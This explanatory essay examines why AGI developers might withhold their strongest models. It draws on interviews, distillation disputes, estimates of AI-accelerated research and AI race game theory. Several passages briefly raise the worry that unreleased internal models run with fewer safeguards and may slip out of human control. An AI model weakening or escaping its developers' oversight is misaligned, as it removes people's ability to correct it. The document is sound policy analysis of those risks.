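# Why an AGI Developer Might Hold Back Its Best Models, and How Competition Shapes What the Public Gets

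## What a developer decides when it decides whether to release a model

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Companies define it differently. OpenAI describes systems "generally smarter than humans", while Google DeepMind describes AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks (both cited in Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, *AI Behind Closed Doors*, 2025). No agreed test exists, so a developer could believe it had built AGI while its rivals denied it.

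A company that builds AGI, or comes close, can use its product to design the next one, which a carmaker cannot do with a car. This changes the usual commercial calculation. The company can sell the model, keep it for its own use, or sell a weaker version and keep the better one.

People close to the industry disagree sharply about whether a developer should release its best models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November based on more than two dozen sources, describes alarm among staff at the two companies. Eight days later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued nearly the opposite in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had suggested a waiting period, at first of 60 to 90 days, before a developer may use a newly trained model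 to help build a stronger one. Patel wanted to add the condition that the public have the model throughout the wait.

### The terms

Releasing a model means making it available to outside users, whether to everyone or to selected customers. A withheld model is finished, or at least usable, but its developer chooses not to release it generally. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, by Acharya and Delaney, describes one such case. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it planned to withhold for months another model that could perform at gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition.

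A weakened model is a public model that its developer has deliberately made less capable, or more restricted, than one it already has. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes the "helpful-only" versions that AI companies use in their own research, which comply with any request. Customers get a version with refusal training and content filters, which may be just as capable but won't answer dangerous questions. This is the most common kind of weakening, though it is so familiar that few people would call it that.

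The internal-public gap is the distance between a developer's best internal model and its best public one. It can be measured in time or in capability. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before the public could use it. If AI research speeds up, a company that always releases six months late will leave the public further behind in capability each year.

Internal deployment is harder to define, because researchers disagree about what it should cover. One question is whether it includes a model that a company both uses for its own work and sells. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude Code, a programming tool, and can also give the tool access to Anthropic's private code. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it, and Kwon and Casper use the same test. *Internal Deployment in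 the AI Act* (2025) adapts that definition and adds that the exclusivity can be temporary or permanent.

Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, define internal deployment by what a model does rather than by whether only the developer can use it. A model is internally deployed if the developer gives it privileged tasks, meaning tasks that materially shape the developer's AI research, its development work or the infrastructure behind them. They argue that a model that helps train its successor raises much the same concerns whether or not customers can also buy it. They would call models that only the developer can use "unreleased models" and study them separately.

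The wider definition suits a question about release better, because it lets us say that a company uses a model internally without implying that it refuses to sell it. The term "withheld model" already covers that refusal. The narrower definition also has some merit, because it picks out the models that get no outside scrutiny. Kwon and Casper point out that when a model is on sale, users report faults, researchers analyse it, and journalists and competitors examine it. When a model stays inside the company, outsiders learn only what the company chooses to tell them.

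### Two claims and where they come from

Two claims about AGI developers need testing. The first is that a company with AGI would delay release to preserve its best model's lead over its nearest rival's. The second is that competition would then push the company to release a steady series of weakened models to the public, each better than the last but worse than what the company uses itself.

Both come from an exchange in the comments on a post about a different question. The post, Davidson and Hadshar's *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, asked whether it would be good to merge the West's AGI projects, by which they mostly meant the American ones. Forethought, a research organisation, published it in December 2024 and labelled it a rough research note. Davidson and Hadshar wrote that competition gives companies a strong reason to sell better products sooner, to more people and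 at lower prices, while a lone project would not need to sell its most advanced systems to keep up with anyone. To counter the danger of hoarding, they proposed requiring the leading project to offer cheap access to models close to its best.

A commenter questioned the economics, arguing that a single project far ahead of everyone would have every reason to sell, because it could charge much more than its model cost to run. Five evenly matched projects might not bother, since each would expect the others to undercut it. One of the two authors replied that a company with a big lead could make money and keep its lead by selling weaker models at a large mark-up and using its most advanced ones to entrench its position. The author also asked what would stop one of the five evenly matched projects from selling at a decent price. The commenter then accepted the authors' original statement, with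 the qualification that selling the best model would still bring in income, even if the wish to hoard it may outweigh that income. The central question is which of the two weighs more, and interviewers have since put a version of it to 25 AI researchers.

In an April 2025 post on training AGI in secret, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, guessed that the delay would be three to nine months. His guess is not a measurement, but it makes the claim specific enough to check.

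In the 2024 exchange, the company that sells weak models and keeps strong ones has no close rival, and competition pushes better models out. The claim about weakened models therefore does not follow directly from that exchange. Competition produces a steady series of weakened models only in an intermediate case, where a developer has a rival but is well ahead of it. Suppose a developer's internal model is nine months ahead of anything a rival sells. The developer can release a version one month ahead of the rival's, win the customers, and keep the other eight months of progress for itself. When the rival improves, the developer releases the next version. Competition sets a minimum for the public model, and the developer can hold back everything above it. There is almost nothing to hold back if the lead shrinks to a few weeks. With no rival at all, the minimum disappears and the public gets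 whatever earns the developer the most.

Holding back is less stable if several developers have strong models in reserve. Each needs to beat only what the others sell, so all of them could hold back for a while. But any one could take customers from the rest by releasing a slightly stronger model, and the others would have to respond. How long they hold back depends on how much each developer values those customers compared with the research it could do in private.

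### What each choice brings

Releasing a model brings in revenue, and a company cannot rely on investors' money forever. It also attracts users, who find faults the company's testers missed, and builds the company's reputation, which makes it easier to hire researchers and raise capital.

The revenue from releasing a model depends on who else is selling. The commenter in the 2024 exchange under Davidson and Hadshar's post offered a toy example. Setting up a service, including misuse monitoring and a web interface, costs $10 million. A company that sells alone makes $100 million. If several companies sell, the price falls to the cost of running the model, and each company loses the $10 million it spent on setup. Every company would therefore most like to be the only seller, but would rather nobody sold than be one of several sellers.

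This outcome is easily upset. While nobody sells, any company can go after the $100 million by moving first, deterred only by the expectation that the others will punish it. The commenter also thought the outcome unlikely. A rough version of the service might be cheap to launch, and customers are imperfectly informed, so the first seller keeps an advantage even after others match its product. Markets don't usually leave a service unsold when one company could profit from it. So the example supports release more than restraint, at least among equally matched companies.

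Withholding a model saves computing power. Chips used to serve customers cannot run experiments at the same time, so a developer short of chips has to choose between the two. Withholding also protects the developer's lead, because a rival with access to the model can cheaply copy some of its ability through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

Stix and colleagues argue that most of the lead would come from using the model inside the company. Researchers' labour is the scarcest and most valuable in an AI company. A company that could automate it might go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, and income from selling access could look small by comparison. These figures are illustrations, not estimates. Still, the temptation to hoard should grow with capability, because a model that cannot do research is worth more to customers than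 to its maker, and at some point that may reverse. Stix and colleagues mention one company, Safe Superintelligence, that appears to have skipped the sales stage. It has announced that safe superintelligence is its only goal and only product, which implies that it will keep everything it builds on the way for internal use.

Withholding a model also spares the developer customer misuse and the legal liability that could follow. But keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe, as Anthropic told Axios, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Internal versions often run with fewer safeguards and wider permissions, which Kwon and Casper say include the ability to launch training runs and change experimental code. Someone could also steal an unreleased model.

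A developer can also choose restricted access, releasing the model only to vetted customers or blocking some abilities for everyone else. This brings in less revenue than a full release but keeps some of the protection of withholding the model. Business Today describes one form now under consideration, in which outsiders would have access to the strongest systems only through business, scientific and mathematical applications.

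### Four motives that look alike

A developer may hold a model back for advantage, for safety, because the model costs too much to run, or because it lacks the computing power to serve it. The last two reasons are easy to confuse, but when cost is the obstacle, customers will not pay enough to cover the cost of running the model, whereas in a shortage of computing power they would pay enough but the developer lacks the chips to serve them.

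All four motives have the same visible result, which is that a model exists but the public cannot use it. OpenAI's 2025 mathematics model is an example, since any of the four could explain a delay of some months. The developer's behaviour around the delay could distinguish the motives.

| Motive | What an outsider would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Advantage | Heavy use of the model in the developer's own AI research; silence about how it works; release soon after a rival catches up |
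| Safety | Published tests that name a particular danger; early access for vetted users; release once a safeguard is ready |
| Cost | Little use of the model even inside the company; a very high price, or a cheaper and smaller substitute; release once running costs fall |
| Lack of computing power | Usage limits and waiting lists on products already on sale; release once new data centres open |

A developer can honestly withhold a model from the public because criminals might misuse it, yet let its own staff use it all day. But heavy internal use undercuts the safety explanation if the danger is that nobody can control the model's behavior. The worries in the Axios report are largely of this second kind. According to Business Today's account, researchers have not found reliable technical means to control how the unreleased models behave in internal tests. The account also describes these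 models as far more capable than the public ones, though this is based on insiders' descriptions rather than measurement. A developer that took those worries seriously would limit its own use of the models as well as its sales.

Actions that set a developer back are stronger evidence of its motives than its explanations. Anthropic says that it may slow or hold back future releases at commercial cost. It has also already delayed the early training of a recent model to strengthen security, Business Today reports. The pursuit of competitive advantage doesn't explain that delay well, because delaying training reduces a developer's lead, whereas delaying a release can protect it.

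Better evidence would have to come from the companies. Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies disclose, among other things, the share of their internal computing that goes to running internally deployed models, and broadly how those models differ in ability from the public ones. A large shift of computing towards internal research would suggest that a company was holding models back for competitive advantage. A gap confined to one dangerous field, such as breaking into computer systems, would fit a safety motive better. Charnock and colleagues warn that outsiders could not easily verify such reports, and that rivals might do the same if they learned that one company had moved its computing to internal research.

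Release dates are the only evidence of a developer's reasons that outsiders can check without its help, and even they sometimes mislead. If a developer finishes its safeguards and releases a model the same week a competitor launches, an outsider who knows only the dates will think it was responding to the competitor.

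## Why 25 AI researchers expected labs to keep or sell their best models

People who work on AI are better placed than most outsiders to guess what a developer would do with a model that can do AI research. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, published in March 2026. They asked each participant to suppose that AI systems could significantly speed up AI research, and to say whether companies would release such systems or keep them internal, and whether they would use them to make money or to do more research.

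### Who took part and what they expected

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 25 took part. They found seven by searching for papers on AI that improves itself or automates research, and eight through workshops at two machine-learning conferences. They found the other ten through professional contacts and by asking earlier participants to suggest people who might disagree with them. Seven participants worked at leading AI companies and four used to. Nine were academics, including five doctoral students, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

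Field read the transcripts and grouped the recurring arguments into themes. Nobody repeated the exercise, so a second reader might have sorted the arguments differently. The team gave the anonymised transcripts one at a time to Claude, Anthropic's model, which classified each participant's overall position as expecting internal use, expecting public release, uncertain or conditional, or no clear position.

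Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep research-capable models internal, four expected public release, and six took a position in between. Three of those six said it would depend on the company. Participants generally used "internal" to mean that the public and customers would not have access to the model, though government agencies might.

The abstract gives a higher figure, reporting that 17 of the 25 expected systems with advanced coding or research abilities to be "increasingly reserved for internal use" at companies or governments. This expectation is looser because it covers coding models as well as research models and describes a trend rather than a decision. Someone who thinks companies will keep more of their strong models but still sell some would agree with it, and could still fall into the middle group of six. But that can't explain the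 whole difference. The ten who expected internal use and the six in the middle make 16, so at least one of the 17 must have given an answer that Claude labelled as unclear or as expecting public release. Field and colleagues do not explain how they counted the 17. Ten out of 20 is the safer figure, and those ten are 40% of everyone interviewed.

Neither number measures what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues acknowledge that they did not sample at random, although they deliberately looked for contrarians. People who have published on self-improving AI, or who will spend an hour discussing it, probably take the idea more seriously than their colleagues do. The participants were also mostly scientists and students, whereas executives decide what a company releases. Before asking what companies would do, the interviewers had already asked about *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario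 in which a company keeps its strongest model to itself.

The participants' most common arguments for withholding models were protecting the developer's lead over its competitors (12 transcripts), scarce computing power (10) and fear that the technology would spread (6). Financial pressure to sell came up in ten transcripts. Seven participants thought that a government might stop a company from keeping its best model to itself, and one of them imagined the FBI raiding the company. Six pointed to differences in business model and culture, such as Meta's tradition of open-source release.

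### Protecting the lead

A model that speeds up AI research helps anyone who uses it, including a competitor's engineers. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its rival and has a model that doubles the speed of research. If it keeps the model to itself for six months, it does twelve months of ordinary work while the rival does six, so its lead grows from six months of work to twelve.

If the developer sells the model instead, both companies work at double speed. The developer's lead then stays at six months of ordinary work instead of growing, and the rival can do that work in three months.

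The argument depends on the rival having nothing comparable. If the rival has an equally good model, it will use that instead, and the developer gains little by refusing to sell. Protecting a lead should therefore matter more to a company that is clearly ahead than to one in a close race. The argument also assumes that the model doubles the speed of research. If it makes research only a tenth faster, the developer gains much less by withholding it.

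Participants in three transcripts doubted that a company could keep its lead even if it released nothing, because employees change jobs, spies steal secrets and other laboratories make the same discoveries independently. If they are right, a developer that withholds its models gives up sales for a few months' head start.

### What computing power is worth inside the company

Participant 10, a former researcher at a leading AI company, gave the clearest account of the choice between using chips for research and using them to serve customers. He argued that AI research is so valuable that $100,000 of computing might do work that would otherwise cost $1,000,000 in researchers' salaries.

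If the company uses the $100,000 of computing internally, it saves $900,000 after paying for the computing. To make more by selling the same amount of computing, it would have to charge customers more than $1,000,000, or ten times the cost. That is a profit margin on sales of more than 90%, before counting any other expense. In general, if a dollar of computing replaces *m* dollars of salary, selling is more profitable when the margin exceeds 1 − 1/*m*. The company would need a margin above 75% if the $100,000 replaced $400,000 of salary, and above 50% if it replaced $200,000.

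A 90% margin would be hard to sustain against a competitor that could charge less for a similar product. On these numbers, competition makes selling less attractive, because it lowers the price customers pay without lowering the value of the research. Competition could therefore lead a company to hold back its better models, if it can operate without the revenue from selling them.

Participant 10's figures are a guess, and they describe an average. A developer has to decide how to use its next $100,000 of computing, which adds less value to research the more computing research already has. AI systems that do research need chips to test their ideas as well as chips to run on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If a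 company ran ten times as many AI researchers without adding chips for experiments, many of them would have to wait to test their ideas.

A developer would do best to move chips into research only while the added computing is worth more there than customers would pay for it. At a 60% margin, customers would pay $250,000 for computing that costs the developer $100,000, so the developer should stop when another $100,000 of computing for research would replace less than $250,000 of salary. It would then use its remaining chips to serve customers. A shortage of chips therefore explains high prices and usage limits better than it explains a complete refusal to sell.

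Outside customers may also find uses the developer would never think of. This argument came up in four transcripts. Participant 4, a researcher at a leading company, thought AI companies had vast incentives to trade with the rest of the world because they know much less than outsiders about every field other than AI. A drug company that used the model to save a year of laboratory work might well pay more than ten times the cost of the computing.

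The salary comparison also leaves out what the company does with its income. Cunningham and colleagues model a second feedback loop in which better AI brings in revenue, which buys chips, which produce better AI. They consider it self-evident that this loop already operates at individual companies. A developer that diverts chips from customers to research this year may be able to afford fewer chips next year. That matters less when chips are so scarce that extra money cannot buy them quickly.

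Developers have begun to use more computing to run their models for internal work. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run models that write code for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. This growth is hard to interpret without knowing the starting share. A hundredfold rise from 0.1% would bring it to 10%, and Cunningham and colleagues think this kind of spending is probably still small compared with salaries and experiments. Because the figure is a share of research computing, the chips may have come from other research rather than from serving customers.

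### Distillation and hidden reasoning

The third reason for withholding combines a safety worry with a mainly commercial one. Some participants did not trust outsiders to use a powerful model responsibly, and others expected rivals to copy it. Field and colleagues counted both under security and the spread of capabilities, so the six transcripts do not show how many people were worried about copying.

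To copy a stronger model by distillation, a rival opens one or more ordinary accounts and sends the model many questions about whatever it wants its own model to learn, such as programming problems. It collects the answers and throws out the bad ones, which is easy with programs because it can run them. It then trains its own model on the remaining questions and answers, adjusting the model's parameters so that each word of the stronger model's answer becomes more likely. Finally, it tests the result and sends more questions about any weak spots.

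The rival avoids much of the expensive trial and error that the first developer used to teach its model to solve the problems. It still needs a decent model of its own to start from, and it never obtains the original model's parameters or training methods.

Current models usually write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps are especially useful to a rival that wants to copy the model. For example, when the answer to a difficult mathematics problem is a single number, a rival that can see the working can train its own model to imitate every step. With only the number, the rival's model has to find a route to the answer by itself, which takes far more computing. Hiding the working helps less when the answer is a long computer program, since the program reveals much of how the model solved the problem.

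When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it withheld the model's full reasoning and showed users a summary instead. The company listed competitive advantage among its reasons, along with user experience and its wish to monitor the model's reasoning. Developers rarely cite competition so openly as a motive for holding something back.

Hiding the reasoning did not end the dispute. In early 2025, OpenAI claimed that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had trained models on the outputs of OpenAI's models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to do the same with Claude. Both accusers compete with the companies they accused, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much of those companies' progress came from copying. Still, the complaints make the participants' fear credible, and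 developers have acted on it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the model not to respond to prompts its filters flagged as distillation attempts, according to The Batch's *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents*.

Participant 18, a doctoral student, expected companies to train a large model and never release it, both because it would cost too much to run and because rivals could distil it. They would instead distil it themselves into cheaper models to sell, much as in the *AI 2027* scenario, where the public gets the smaller model. Rivals could still copy the cheaper models, but these would already be weaker than the original.

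### Rivals who use the model to build the next one

A rival can also benefit from a released model without copying it, by using it to do AI research. Suppose a developer pays for the research to build a second model with its first and a third with its second, then sells the third. A fast follower can use that model to build a fourth without having paid for the earlier research. Self-improving AI would then help competitors catch up rather than secure the developer's lead.

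Anthropic's Dario Amodei has argued the opposite, that because AI can eventually help to make better AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025). Both views can be right, depending on who has access to the model. The lead can last if the developer keeps the model or controls what others do with it, but a fast follower has a chance to catch up if the developer sells it without limits. The fast-follower argument is therefore a reason to withhold the model.

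But the follower's position is weaker than the example implies. It needs its own chips to train the fourth model. It also lacks the developer's private code, data and records of failed experiments, which the developer's copy of the model can use. And if the developer waited some months before selling the third model, it may have nearly finished the fourth by the time the follower starts.

Anthropic used Fable 5 to test whether a developer can sell a model and still stop rivals from using it this way. At launch, Anthropic had deliberately made Fable 5 less helpful for building highly capable AI, such as designing systems to train large models. Users could not see this limit, unlike those on biology and computer security. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic and defended it as a way to avoid speeding up those most willing to break its terms, as Fortune (2026) reported.

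Developers and researchers were furious, mainly because Anthropic had not planned to tell users when it was giving them poorer answers. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic soon apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It also made the limit visible. It would now send flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, and notify the user.

Anthropic stopped hiding the limit but kept it in place. The Batch objected even to the visible version, comparing it to Microsoft forbidding people to use Windows to write programs that compete with its own. A limit of this kind loses a developer far less revenue than withholding the whole model, since nearly all customers can still buy what they want. It may not stop a determined competitor, who could split a research project into ordinary programming requests that no filter would flag. The motive is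 uncertain, because a company could impose the same limit to protect its market share or to slow other people's AI research for safety's sake. Anthropic has warned in *When AI builds itself* that AI capable of fully building its own successors might increase the risk of humans losing control.

### Whether internal use compounds

Every argument for withholding a model is stronger if AI research compounds, with each better model speeding up the next improvement. A developer could then turn a small lead into a large one by using its model privately. If private use brings only a modest gain, the developer gives up revenue for little in return.

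In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" is the second-highest level on a scale designed by the research organisation Epoch AI, and means that the AI completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work, but it is not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's busiest internal platform.

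Anthropic drew the index from Slack messages and other internal records. The company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The percentage would also change depending on how a company divided its work into tasks.

Yet Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in its overall rate of progress. The two findings are compatible. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, Claude would have to do half the work instantly. Claude also helps with much of the remaining work, so 1.35 is not a strict ceiling, but taking over a large share of tasks can produce a much smaller gain in speed.

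Anthropic says its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, people at the company now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it. Progress does not increase in proportion to the amount of code if someone still has to read it or if it has to wait for an experiment to finish.

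Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating by itself, with no increase in staff or chips. They multiply three quantities:

*r* × *e* × *c* > 1

Here *r* is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more growth in research effort. Algorithmic efficiency means how little computing it takes to train a model to a given standard. The extra research effort that comes from more capable AI is *e*, and the extra capability that comes from more efficient algorithms is *c*. If the product of the three is below 1, progress slows unless the company keeps adding people and chips.

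They put *r* at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They put *c* at about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. They have almost no direct evidence about *e*, which would have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means one extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

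For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual productivity gain at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a February 2025 model with no clearly proven benefit for engineers. Anthropic staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, which is roughly what a 9% gain per point compounds to over 16 points. At 15% per point, they would be more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold gain would mean only about 4% per point.

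The threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues' calculation assumes that algorithmic efficiency improves threefold each year, but they also list a newer estimate of tenfold across the whole process of building a model. Using tenfold and changing nothing else raises *r* to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, which would put the 9% estimate above it. But research effort may also have grown faster than they assume since companies began using coding agents heavily, which would push the threshold back up. In a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI systems' abilities, two of the economists called the calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

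The gain per point also seems to be rising. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with human researchers' decisions, its 2025 models did better half the time, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time. The models are still far from replacing the researchers, but a developer deciding whether to withhold a model will care more about next year's gains than last year's.

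At the strength that Cunningham and colleagues estimate, a developer that keeps a model for its own research still moves faster than it otherwise would, and faster than a rival without the model. But it can't keep pulling away through that research alone, because it will need more chips and people, which sales help pay for. Only above the threshold could a company in principle stop selling and continue to accelerate with the chips and people it already had.

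The gains may also be uneven. Cunningham and Shetty's *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) suggests that AI agents do best where testing an idea takes few resources, such as changing a model's instructions or the software around it. They do worse at improving the first and longest stage of training, where tests take many more. Cunningham and colleagues also consider the possibility that AI might improve quickly at the narrow skills needed to make algorithms more efficient, but slowly at most of what the economy needs. In that case, a developer's internal model could be far better than its public one at AI research but only slightly better at anything a typical customer would pay for.

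## What models of an AI race say about secrecy and release

The value of a lead depends on how rivals respond to it. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, can be used to estimate that value. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how much safety a team would give up to win an AI race. Several later papers extend this model. The original doesn't cover whether a team would sell the AI it had built, but it can be extended to do so.

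### How a pursuing rival lowers safety

Several teams compete to build the first true AI. Each has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. Each then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. A team with capability 0.9 that takes every precaution scores −0.1 and loses to a team with capability 0.6 that takes none.

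The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* (enmity) is how much the team minds a rival winning. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. The leader wants to be as safe as possible, but if it is too careful, the other team will overtake it. The choice facing the team behind determines how careful the leader can be.

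If the laggard lets the leader win, it can expect a payoff of *s*(1 − *e*), which is the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by what the laggard thinks a rival's success is worth. To win instead, it has to make up the gap by cutting its own safety below *s* − *D*. Its AI would then work with a probability just under *s* − *D*, and its expected payoff would be the same number, since it values its own success at 1. It will let the leader win as long as

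*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *D*

which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. The leader chooses the highest level of safety that meets this condition, up to a maximum of 1:

*s* = min(1, *D*/*e*)

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. If it chose 0.7, the laggard's expected payoff would be 0.35 from losing and almost 0.4 from cutting its own safety enough to win, so it would overtake. At 0.6, losing and overtaking both give the laggard about 0.3. With the same lead and enmity of 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. Once the lead is as large as the enmity, the leader can be completely safe.

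The lead has the same units as safety, so a lead of 0.3 is the advantage a team would get by cutting its safety by 0.3. The lead doesn't correspond to any number of months or benchmark points.

A developer with a lead can therefore be more cautious. This makes motives harder to tell apart, because even a developer that cares only about safety has a reason to protect its lead.

### Why more knowledge can raise the danger

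Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations, in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. A company that knows its budget and staff may still not know its own capability, because it may not know how hard AI is to build.

The table applies their formulas to a race with the highest enmity (*e* = 1) and *µ* = 2, which means that differences in capability can be up to twice as large as the most a team could gain by cutting safety. The percentages follow from these assumptions and are not forecasts.

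| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know its own capability can't tell whether cutting safety would win it the race or just add risk to a race it would have won anyway. When there are only two teams, this uncertainty is enough to keep both fully safe. When there are five, each has only a one-in-five chance of winning. Since the extra risk a team takes harms it only if it wins, each of the five has less to lose by cutting safety than it would in a two-team race, and just as much to gain.

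If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams are careful and weak ones take risks with safety. A weak team wins only when all the others are weak too, which is fairly unlikely. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the danger comes from close races, because the leader has to cut safety whenever the runner-up is near. With two teams and a large *µ*, the teams are close in capability more often than they are both weak.

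In some cases, though, knowing a rival's capability reduces the danger. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and *µ* of only 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if each knows both teams' capabilities. Extra teams can also reduce the danger slightly when *µ* is high and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak team is then less likely to win.

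For AI companies, release is one way in which rivals learn how capable a developer is.

### What happens if the leader releases its model

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' race never sell anything. An extension that is not in their paper lets the leader release its current AI model before the race ends. The release shrinks its lead, because rivals can copy the model or do research with it. If the lead falls from 0.3 to 0.2 while enmity stays at 0.5, the leader's safety falls from 0.6 to 0.4, and the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 60%.

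The leader's expected payoff also falls by 0.2, so sales would have to be worth at least a fifth as much to the leader as winning the race safely. A company would find it hard to earn that much from one model if it expects AGI to transform the economy, but might manage it if it expects AGI to be a good product in a crowded market.

The downside of a release depends on how big the lead was beforehand. Suppose that releasing a model always shrinks the leader's lead by a third, and that enmity is still 0.5.

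| Lead before release | Lead after release | Safety before | Safety after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

A developer with a moderate lead has the most reason to hold back its best model, because releasing it would reduce safety the most. A developer that is barely ahead has little safety to lose, and one that is very far ahead can release its model and still be completely safe. The developer with a moderate lead could also sell a weakened model. If that reduced its lead from 0.3 to 0.28, its safety would fall only to 0.56.

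The extension uses an invented figure for the loss and leaves out many effects of a release. Revenue buys chips, which could restore the developer's lead. Customers find faults that testers missed, which could make the next model safer without slowing its developer down. The race also has only one round, so the rival can't respond with a release of its own.

Releasing a model might even make rivals less hostile, since they would share in the benefits. If enmity fell from 0.5 to 0.33 while the lead fell to 0.2, the leader's safety would return to about 0.6. *The IAEA Solution*, a race model published by the research organisation GovAI, explores a bargain of this kind, in which the leader shares some of its technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. Sometimes each side does better by keeping the pact than by breaking it, so no outside enforcement is needed.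 The pact is more like a treaty than a product release, but it shows how a leader could give up part of its lead and end up in a safer race.

### How the length of the race matters

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds. Teams earn a small income from the market in every round, and the first to finish gets a much larger prize. Careless teams move faster than careful ones but risk losing everything they have earned. Simulated teams meet in pairs, and successful strategies spread because other teams imitate them.

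In a short race, the final prize matters far more than the income along the way. Suppose careless teams are 1.5 times as fast as careful ones. Two careless teams reach the prize sooner but may lose it, and both would do better being careful if the risk of losing it is above 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%. But a careful team racing a careless one gets no share of the prize, so carelessness still spreads whenever the risk is below 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or 78%.

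Rules that enforce safety therefore help when the risk is between 33% and 78%. Teams are careful anyway when the risk is higher. When it is lower, Han and colleagues find that the rules do harm because they delay a benefit worth the risk. This finding might not hold if a failure also hurt the public, however, because the study measures welfare by the teams' average payoff. Adding teams widens the range in which the rules help.

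In a long race, the income from each round outweighs the final prize, and careful teams usually do well. The result then depends much more on how often careless teams get caught. If the risk is low enough, teams can even be more careful than is good for them, and Han and colleagues suggest encouraging them to take more risk.

Teams in this model don't decide whether to sell, because each earns its share of the market automatically, but comparing that income with the prize can still inform the decision. In Han and colleagues' main example, the prize is 10,000 and the income is 4 per round, so the prize is worth more per round than the market only if the race lasts fewer than 2,500 rounds. By the same reasoning, a developer that thinks AGI is a year away should care less about sales than one that thinks it is 20 years away.

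### Races between states

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins, but real research involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states competing for a dangerous military technology, where the better performer is more likely to win but not certain to. Decisiveness is the paper's term for how strongly performance affects the chance of winning. With a performance advantage of 0.1, a state wins about 52% of the time if decisiveness is 1, 73% of the time if it is 10, and almost always if it is 100. As decisiveness grows without limit, the result for the leader's safety approaches the same *D*/*e* as before.

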